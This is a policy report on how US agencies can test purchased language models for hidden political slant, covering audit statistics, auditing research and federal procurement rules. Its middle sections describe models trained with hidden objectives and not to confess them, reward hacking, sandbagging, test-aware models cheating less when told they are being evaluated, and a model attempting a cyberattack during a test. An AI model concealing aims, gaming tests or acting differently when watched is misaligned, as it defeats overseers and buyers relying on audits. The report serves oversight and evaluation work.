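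An agency can adapt IssueBench's method to build a test that better reflects its own use. It would collect requests its staff have made and replace the subject of each with matched subjects from both sides, such as the evidence for and against work requirements. It would run each pair through the finished product, with its system prompt, search tool and files in place, in every language its staff use. It would repeat each pair in several wordings and count, for each topic, how often each side got the worse response.

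More detailed measurements require many more prompt pairs. Measuring ten topics with a margin of 2.7 points each, at a score near 92 percent, would take about 4,000 independent pairs, or 8,000 answers. Generating the answers costs little, but people still have to write the pairs and check the grader. A smaller office might test only the two or three topics on which its briefings matter most. Such a test can measure only the slant that its prompts trigger.

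## Can a hidden slant be found before purchase?

An agency can find some hidden slants before it buys a model, especially if it has an idea of the topic or who would benefit, but it can't prove that a model has none. The main difficulty is conditional behaviour, which appears only on certain topics, for certain users or in certain settings.

Research cited in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that models from Chinese developers refuse politically sensitive questions much more often than other models do, and that their answers are shorter and less accurate. A buyer who tested such a model only on tax law could miss this. Most buyers would know to ask about subjects the Chinese government censors, but they would have no similar reason to check for a slant on a pending merger or a dispute over water rights.

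### What 1,000 clean answers prove

Suppose an agency draws 1,000 requests at random from its staff's work, runs them through a model and finds no slanted answers. If the model slants a share *p* of its answers, the chance of getting 1,000 clean ones is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If an agency tests a model on 1,000 queries and finds no slanted answers, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate of slanted answers is below about 0.3 percent. That still allows up to 3,000 slanted answers in a million queries. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers with no slant found. The 3,000 slanted answers might do little harm if they were scattered across every subject, but they could do a lot if they all concerned one bill in the month before a vote.

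The 0.3 percent limit assumes that the requests are independent and that the grader catches every slanted answer. The limit is much weaker when those assumptions fail or when the agency wants to know about a single topic.

| What the agency tested, with no slant found | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent requests from all its work | 0.3% of all answers |
| The same, with a grader that misses half of slanted answers | 0.6% of all answers |
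| 100 requests, each reworded ten times, if rewording never changes the result | 3% of all answers |
| 20 requests on one topic | 14% of answers on that topic |
| No requests on a topic | No limit for that topic |

An agency that spread its 1,000 requests evenly over 50 topics would have only 20 on each, so the model could slant one answer in seven on any of them undetected. Random sampling can also miss a topic. If one request in a thousand concerns water rights, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of including none. A model that slanted every answer on water rights would still be within the 0.3 percent limit, but the official who handles water rights would get slanted answers every time.

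These sums also assume that a grader can recognise slant in a single answer, but a slight preference for one side's terms may be visible only across many. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical method to detect ideological steering from answers alone. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses an automated auditor that is told to ask questions of under ten words, such as "Pick one", and to restart the conversation each time because earlier context can mask a subtle bias. After 15 to 20 answers, the auditor looks for anything that comes up far more often than chance would explain. Officials usually send longer requests with documents attached, so an agency would need to test those as well.

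### What each level of access adds

An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's answers. White-box access also includes the model's internals, such as the numbers it computes as it writes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

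| Access | What an auditor can do | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Question the finished product repeatedly | Slant on untested topics, and the cause of any slant found |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy further, for example to report hidden aims | Aims the copy fails to report, while some of its reports may be false |
| Internals | Look for signs of a topic or aim that the answers don't mention | The meaning of many internal signals, and the training data |
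| Training data and records | Search for slanted examples, rater instructions and prompt changes | Deleted records, and data that looks harmless |

Fine-tuning access doesn't always require the developer to hand over the model, since some developers let customers train a copy on the developer's servers. White-box auditors can fine-tune too, but they often can't see the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. The paper argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because a model's answers are direct evidence about the system. A developer's document, by contrast, might describe an earlier version or leave out the system prompt.

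Access to an earlier version of a model can be as useful as deeper access to the current one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which an automated auditor compared a model's internals before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than auditors that could only prompt the model. An agency could use this method when an integrator has fine-tuned a freely downloadable model, since the original is public and the agency would need only the altered copy.

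### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had one group train a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way answers are scored (reward hacking). Four other teams, with different levels of access to the model, then tried to identify the objective. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

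One of the methods breaks the model's internal numbers into features people can interpret. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that this method could recover the hidden objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Marks's team also introduced a method that makes the model write the user's next message, which may reveal something the model was trained to hide in its answers. Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the model did have a hidden objective to find.

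In a similar exercise in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. AuditBench reports that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

AuditBench is larger and easier to repeat because an AI agent does the searching. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

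| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that supplies varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

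The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals, only controls that an ordinary chat window lacks, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's answer. The honesty adjustment did worse than chat alone, partly because models often reported faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

The regulation example is the closest to an agency's problem. In one group of models that were relatively easy to audit, chat alone exposed the hidden scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that describes the model's internals in words raised that to 14, and the helper that wrote varied openings raised it to 15. The same tools helped much less on the hardest group, which had learned its behaviour from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess it. The average success rate for that group was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than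 2.1 percentage points. An agency would not know which group its vendor's model resembled.

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't indicate how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. That matters to a buyer, who could receive ten plausible reports of hidden behaviour for every bidder's model. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the tools.

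Lamerton and Roger planted loyalty to a particular politician in three sizes of an open model. The loyalty showed only in narrow circumstances, and otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants. Auditors with black-box access never found it without knowing which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what circumstances triggered it. Once they had the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of attempts. The researchers tried each technique only 30 times on each model, so a technique that never found the loyalty could still have a true detection rate of up to about 10 percent.

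An auditor who suspects a particular beneficiary can swap in other names and compare the results, as in paired-prompt testing. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew which politician the model favoured and under what circumstances, 18 percent of their attempts produced loyal behaviour. The same questions about four other politicians produced it in 4 to 8 percent of attempts. An auditor with no suspected beneficiary would need 30,000 conversations to check 50 topics against 30 possible beneficiaries, with 20 conversations for each combination. An agency could reduce that number by starting with the vendor's owners and the policies that most affect the vendor's business.

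Auditors had a better chance of finding a slant when they could examine the training data. A monitoring model read 100 random conversations from each training set and scored each for how concerning it was. When planted examples made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven conversations with the top score were planted. At about 3 percent, one of the three top-scoring conversations was planted, which would still be enough to prompt an investigation.

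Political slant could be harder to catch this way. Lamerton and Roger's examples encouraged extreme actions, while Graham and colleagues' slanted economics answers were bland enough to pass a moderation check. Sampling could also miss them. If 200 slanted examples were mixed with a million others, a random sample of 100 would have only a 2 percent chance of including at least one. But dilution would also weaken the examples' effect, and an auditor with the whole file could have a model read all of it.

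### Models that recognise tests

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that black-box test results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That is true only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become common in the strongest models.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would act against its developer's or users' intentions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

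A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's results for two earlier Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore treats what models say as a lower bound on what they recognise. It also separates the ability to spot a test from the tendency to act on it, which is harder to measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internals of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones to some degree.

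There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work covers only one task, and the post describes it as very tentative. In 43 percent of transcripts from its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

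AISI's 96 percent figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 has a political slant or hides one. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is, and it could recognise every test and still answer honestly. The test also wasn't about politics. The closest evidence on political answers is the shift that Törnberg and Schimmel found when questioners stated their politics. A model can adapt to its apparent audience without intending to deceive or recognising a test, so a tester who looks like a political scientist could get answers that a department's staff would not.

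The finding makes a clean result less reassuring. An agency that sees balanced answers to a list of obvious political questions has learned only how the model answers such lists. Slanted answers, however, are still strong evidence. After Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI test, often reasoning that the people were simulated, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommended treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

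Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal its slant. In one experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers gave a model a political identity and told it to keep that identity out of its reasoning. The model never mentioned the identity, but its answers still reflected it.

An agency that builds its test from real staff requests can make the test harder for the model to detect by keeping the attachments and typing errors and using ordinary staff accounts. It can also run each request twice, with and without a line announcing a political-bias test. If the announcement makes the answers more balanced, the agency has reason to distrust the vendor's published scores. If nothing changes, the model may be consistent, or it may have detected the test both times.

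### The case against deep access

Developers have good reasons to limit white-box access. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a file that someone can copy. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer could not recall the copy. Stronger access also puts trade secrets at risk, because it brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Deep audits take time from the developer's engineers and need specialists whom few agencies employ. If every city and ministry demanded its own audit, the developer would repeat much the same work each time.

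The security argument is strongest for weights and much weaker for records, because nobody can run a model from a rater's guide or a history of system prompts. These documents may have commercial value, but a confidentiality agreement can cover them.

Auditors can examine a model's internals without taking a copy of it. They could submit analyses to run on the developer's computers and leave with only the results. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to do deeper audits with minimal security risk, and they argue that auditors should disclose what access they had, since a clean result means little if readers don't know that. One trusted auditor could also serve many agencies, which would reduce the cost, though it would still need each agency's prompts and settings to test the finished product.

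Anthropic's arrangement with METR (2026), a group that evaluates advanced models, is an example of limited access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR could query the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR took no payment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. METR studied the model's ability to do AI research, but a political audit could use the same arrangement if the auditor kept control of what it published.

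Most agencies should first request the controls that worked best in AuditBench, because these leave the weights with the developer. They would next ask the developer to search the fine-tuning data while an auditor watches. But a developer can refuse any of these requests when access is voluntary. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

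## What must vendors show before a US agency buys a model?

A developer can refuse to give an auditor access to its model, but a customer can make access a condition of the purchase. US federal rules require at least four kinds of documentation from vendors, much of which large developers already publish. These don't include the results of tests for political slant, but an agency may ask for them. Since October 2026, a standard contract clause has also let agencies run their own tests.

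### The rules of 2025

OMB issued two memos on AI in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI and places its strictest duties on high-impact uses. Before deploying a system for a high-impact use, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and give affected people a way to appeal. These duties depend on how the agency uses the model. A chatbot that only drafts policy briefings would normally fall outside them, so M-25-21 wouldn't require anyone to test it before deployment.

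M-25-22, which governs how agencies buy AI, tells them to avoid dependence on a single vendor, to favour American products, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. OMB later cited M-25-22 when it advised agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures whenever a vendor adds AI features or components to a model already under contract, which could help agencies detect slant introduced after the sale.

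The political standard followed on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order applies two Unbiased AI Principles to the LLMs that agencies buy. Truth-seeking means a model must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion]" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers also may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompted them or can readily see them.

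Truth-seeking resembles the expert-evidence standard that some testers use, and ideological neutrality is closer to equal treatment of both sides. The order doesn't rank them, so an agency has to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

### What M-26-04 tells agencies to request

On 11 December 2025, OMB issued memo M-26-04, with instructions for carrying out the order. The memo covers any LLM that an agency procures, however the agency deploys it, including the policy-briefing chatbot. It also covers models inside other software, and agencies must ask how the developer built and runs those too.

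National security systems are exempt, but OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. Legally, these systems include those used for intelligence work, military command and weapons, but generally not routine administrative systems such as payroll. The memo also doesn't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administration. Agencies that download a free, open-source model don't have to apply the contract requirements, but they should check the model against the principles before using it. When an agency builds its own model, OMB expects similar documentation from the agency's developers.

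Every solicitation for an LLM must request four things from the vendor.

| Required item | What it usually contains | What it could reveal about slant |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The developer's rules on what customers may do with the model | Subjects the developer restricts |
| Model, system or data card | Summaries of training, known risks and test scores | A bias score, if the developer chose to include one |
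| User resources | Tutorials and developer guides | Very little |
| Feedback mechanism | An inbox or contact for reporting outputs that violate the principles | Problems that users notice after the purchase |

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. It can request the system prompt, particularly any instructions for handling information that is contradictory or open to interpretation. It can ask what the filters block, what the developer did to make answers more factual, and whether testers keep trying to provoke biased output. OMB also lists, as things to ask about, training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Knowing about those changes could help an agency find slant that a developer introduced to satisfy a censorship law.

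This optional tier includes bias test results and the methods behind them. OMB gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of a method, so it knew such tests were possible when it left the results off the required list. A vendor that adds its own system prompt, fine-tuning or filters to another company's model has to disclose them only if the agency asks.

There are reasons to keep the minimum short. OMB notes that truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and a small agency buying one would gain little from a report on how the model discusses abortion. Resellers may also be unable to supply the information, because they depend on the developer to cooperate. But M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to make the fuller requests for any use, even drafting policy. It suggests that public-facing models may need more documentation,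 but that suggestion would not cover an internal assistant that writes briefings for ministers or members of Congress.

The memo also sets a stricter requirement, that agencies "must obtain sufficient information" to determine whether a model complies with the principles. A usage policy, a tutorial and an inbox can't establish that, and a card can do so only if it includes relevant tests. An agency that took this requirement seriously would therefore have to go beyond the four items for any politically sensitive work. But each agency judges what is sufficient, so one in a hurry can decide that the minimum is enough.

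OMB also asks agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This discourages the deepest kind of audit but still allows the controls that worked best in AuditBench, which do not reveal weights.

### Deadlines and penalties

The requirements apply to solicitations and orders that agencies issued after 11 December 2025. Agencies should add the terms to older contracts where practicable, and no later than when they are about to use an option to extend. They also had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. An official who notices a slanted answer can thus report it to both the agency and the vendor, but omissions that nobody notices will go unreported.

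OMB tells agencies to describe the relevant requirements as material to the vendor's eligibility and payment. This supports terminating the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. The case for termination is less certain if the vendor tries to correct the violation but fails, since it hasn't refused. Calling the requirements material could also expose the vendor to liability under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment can owe three times the government's loss under that law, so a vendor has good reason to be careful about promising neutrality.

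M-26-04 expires in December 2027, two years after OMB issued it, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no end date, and contract terms signed before then would normally continue to bind the parties.

### Openly disclosed slant

Suppose two vendors each sell an assistant to a social services department, and both system prompts include an instruction to prioritize evidence that work requirements raise employment. One vendor displays the instruction beside the chat window, while the other hides it. The assistants produce the same summaries, but only the hidden instruction clearly breaks the rule against encoding ideological judgements.

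The exception is sensible because an official may legitimately want a one-sided speech, and a company may want to sell a model with a declared point of view. Users who know about the slant can choose another product or try to discount it, though the persuasion experiments had mixed results on whether awareness helps.

The exception also depends on who counts as the end user. The official who types the question may see the instruction, but the minister who reads the finished briefing probably won't. M-26-04 does not define "readily accessible". A sentence deep inside a long system card is public, but few officials would find it.

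The order told OMB to let vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. M-26-04 then made it optional for agencies to request system prompts. An agency that requests only the minimum may never receive the document it would need to tell a permitted slant from a forbidden one.

The ban on encoding judgements applies only to intentional acts. In the study by Graham and colleagues, workplace-advice examples moved GPT-4.1 to the left. An integrator who wrote those examples in good faith would not violate the ban. The agency could still argue that the resulting answers were untruthful or that the model was not a neutral tool. It would have an easier case if the contract limited measured slant, whatever the cause.

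### GSA's first two drafts

Many agencies buy AI through contracts that GSA has already negotiated, so GSA's standard terms can matter more than any one agency's own terms. GSA released its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026. The draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure their systems followed the Unbiased AI Principles, and it gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its only example of an ideological dogma.

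The draft went further than the order by banning contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements without an exception for judgements the user can see. Read literally, it would have barred the vendor in the example above from selling the assistant with the openly displayed instruction. It also let the government request documents on a system's known biases, including commercial and political considerations, advertising and endorsements. An agency could have used these to learn about a vendor's interests as well as its politics.

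Contractors objected to the breadth of GSA's draft clause, its ban on foreign components and the broad licence it gave the government. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the licence terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause.

GSA published a second draft on 17 June. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), it said the issue was complex and it wanted feedback before choosing between a deviation and formal rulemaking. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found the draft milder than the March version in most respects but stricter on neutrality. Contractors now had to ensure compliance,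 because GSA had deleted the words "commercial efforts". GSA had also removed the reference to DEI and instead banned manipulation in favour of any ideological dogma. The new text listed ways to introduce such content, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval sources and system prompts.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors use or integrate other companies' models, so they can't guarantee the models' neutrality or compel developers to disclose how the models work. For example, the draft clause required contractors to state within 30 days of award whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies, but the coalition said developers typically don't give their customers that information.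 It asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate.

The objection has force, but if the integrator has no responsibility for the model and the developer has no contract with the government, nobody has to answer the agency's questions. GSA's drafts tried to solve this by making contractors pass the requirements down. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June terms would reach developers and operators who might not be party to the main contract. Agencies could instead favour integrators whose developers have agreed to disclose.

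Other complaints concerned vague wording. The June draft didn't apply where a model's role was "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase, but Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* pointed out that the draft didn't define this phrase. The Coalition asked what it meant for a model to "process" government data when other software cleans the data first. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed several changes but wanted a phased timetable and a clearer scope. Will's (2026) *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles".

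### The clause that took effect in October

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its purchasing regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explains the process in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Contracting officers may use the new language immediately and must use it from a listed date, which for the AI clause was 19 October 2026. They can decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations after a public comment period.

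| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except common products such as word processors | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature, including document tools |
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure truthfulness and neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
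| Ideological content | Bans dogmas, with DEI as the example | Bans dogma in general | No ban, but the government may test for it |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to reveal them | At any time, revealed only if used against the contractor | Right retained |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set in advance | Up to 25 percent of the affected order |

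GSA has almost eliminated the neutrality duty. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the Unbiased AI Principles. A contractor must instead use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause still lets the government ask for documents and testing methods connected with the principles.

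A GSA spokesperson told Will in general terms that the agency wanted to reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify contractors' obligations and make the terms more commercially workable. The agency had received more than 75 comments over the summer. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

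But the executive order and M-26-04 still require agencies to include terms on both principles. GSA's clause now covers truth-seeking fairly well, but it covers neutrality only through documents and tests. An agency that wants a contractor to promise neutrality has to write that promise into its own order.

"Reasonable efforts" is a weaker commitment than "ensure" because it concerns what the contractor did rather than how the model answers. An agency that found slant in 8 percent of answers would have a claim only if it could show that the contractor had failed to take reasonable steps. To show that, it would need training and testing records that perhaps only the contractor has. But no developer can honestly guarantee a model free of slant. If contracts required that guarantee, every vendor would breach it, and officials would have a pretext to punish whichever one they chose.

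The final clause has a wider scope than the June draft, which is an improvement for an agency worried about slant. The draft excluded models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, so officials who draft text with a built-in assistant could have received slanted suggestions that the clause didn't cover. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final version expressly includes document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature and government data passes through it. The clause doesn't apply when only the contractor uses the model internally. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of standing contracts in November.

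### Tests, notices and suspension

The right to test is the most useful part of the clause for detecting political slant. The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the government can test the system as deployed and configured for its own users. The tests can therefore cover an integrator's system prompt and search tool as well as the underlying model.

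The clause doesn't require an agency to use this right, and an agency without prompts, graders or staff may not be able to. The contractor's obligation is also weaker than the one GSA proposed in March. The proposal required contractors to provide tools for automated testing of the production system, while the final clause calls only for their best efforts to do so. An agency that cares about testing could ask each bidder to demonstrate a full test run before it awards the contract.

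Another provision could help expose slant that enters through search. If a system records the information, the contractor must give the agency a summary of the model's intermediate actions and the sources it retrieved. An official could then see whether most of the documents behind an answer came from one think tank. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so it can't reveal slant that comes from training.

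Contractors must also notify the government within seven calendar days of a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

The seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the change, as Zava notes. If an update goes live on 1 June and the contractor first measures its effect on 20 July, the notice is due on 27 July. By then, officials would have used the altered model for eight weeks. A contractor that never tests for political slant may never identify an increase or have to report one. An agency could largely fix this by requiring the contractor to run a specified test after every update and send the results, good or bad.

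The government can now suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. The new wording lets an agency act on early evidence without first proving a breach, which is useful because slant is hard to prove. It also lets an agency suspend use without identifying a performance problem.

The agency's financial leverage is limited because the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 percent of the order's price. If the agency terminates a $1 million order for cause, the contractor owes at most $250,000 of those costs. On a one-dollar order, it would owe at most 25 cents, however much the agency spent on moving its staff to another system. For companies that charge agencies almost nothing, the threat of losing access to government customers is probably a stronger incentive.

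### The Pentagon's templates and the Energy Department

The Pentagon issued guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their policies. In the memo, John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, describes compliance with the order and M-26-04 as mandatory. The memo comes with three templates. The first is a memorandum in which the office that needs the model chooses which transparency requirements apply to the purchase. The second contains solicitation language telling vendors what documents to provide, and the third contains terms for the final contract.

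Harper reports that the armed services and other parts of the department can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. This helps a contracting officer who has never written a clause on political neutrality. But like M-26-04, it lets the office buying the model decide whether to ask for bias results, which is a weakness because that office usually wants the product soon. An evaluator with no stake in the purchase might choose differently.

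The Energy Department was subject to the same March deadline as other agencies. The national security exemption covers only part of its work, since it runs nuclear weapons laboratories as well as offices that award research grants and regulate appliances. A model on a weapons-design network would be exempt from M-26-04, while a model that summarised public comments on an efficiency standard would need the contract terms. If both offices used the same commercial model, the exemption would change what the vendor had to document but not the model's slant.

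### Who decides what counts as neutral?

A government that defines neutrality can favour its own side in the definition. Executive Order 14319 gives critics good grounds for that worry. The only ideology it names is DEI. Its account of DEI in AI includes faults that people of any party could object to, such as distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating between users. But it also includes concepts that researchers study and dispute, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

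Suppose an official asks a model why average incomes differ between racial groups. A summary of the research would mention education, family wealth, geography and evidence of discrimination. Leaving out discrimination would conflict with truth-seeking, but an official who relied on the order's list could call including it ideological. A vendor worried about its contract might train the model to avoid the subject, in which case the government's purchasing rules would have caused political tuning.

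The administration argues that it is removing a slant that developers introduced. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. It presents the government as a buyer refusing to pay for inaccurate products, and accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Academics and newspapers have tested commercial models and found that most lean left on American political questions. But these tests don't establish that developers intended the slant, and the order bans encoded judgements only when they are intentional.

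Later documents are more even-handed than the order. M-26-04 repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI", GSA dropped its own reference to DEI in June, and the final clause doesn't list forbidden ideas. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Will that the final form offers "less opportunity for political weaponization" than earlier drafts. He still saw some room for an official to coerce a vendor.

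Most of that room comes from the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, agreed that the government should evaluate models for bias. But she worried that ideological content could mean very different things to different people, and that officials might use the phrase to exclude a vendor whose answers they disliked. The government can also choose other factors to test and can suspend a model at any time, so an official could do this without departing far from the wording.

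A future administration of the other party would have the same powers. Without changing the GSA clause, it could write benchmarks that treat scepticism about climate policy as unsolicited ideology, and suspend models that failed them. Supporters of the present rules who would object to that have a reason to want limits on these powers now.

If an agency published its benchmarks, outsiders could check whether they treated both sides alike. To stop vendors from training their models to pass, the agency could publish its grading rules and topics but only a sample of the prompts. It could also give written reasons for any suspension. The GSA clause doesn't require agencies to publish benchmarks or explain suspensions.

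### The First Amendment: buyer or regulator?

The US Constitution gives the government more freedom when it pays for speech than when it regulates speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop doctors in a federally funded family-planning programme from counselling patients about abortion within that programme. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it upheld a law that told a public arts funder to take standards of decency into account. The Court reasoned that vague criteria raise less serious constitutional problems when the government funds speech than when it regulates it. By that reasoning, a court would probably not strike down a contract term requiring neutrality just because the term is vague.

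In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court's majority rejected the idea that a state may interfere with private speech to achieve its own version of ideological balance. A law banning the sale of "woke" models to the public would face the same objection. The executive order avoids it by applying only to what agencies buy.

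The harder question is whether a purchasing condition affects what the seller says to everyone else. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The rule governed their beliefs even outside the funded work. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment can protect a contractor when the government ends its contract in retaliation for criticism.

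How these cases apply to a language model could depend on how the vendor complies. If the vendor writes a separate system prompt for government users, private customers see no change, and the condition looks like an ordinary product specification. But developers generally sell versions of one model to everybody, so a vendor that changed its training data to satisfy an agency would also change the answers the public receives. The June draft came closer to raising that problem than the final clause does, because it named the selection of training data as a forbidden way to introduce ideological content.

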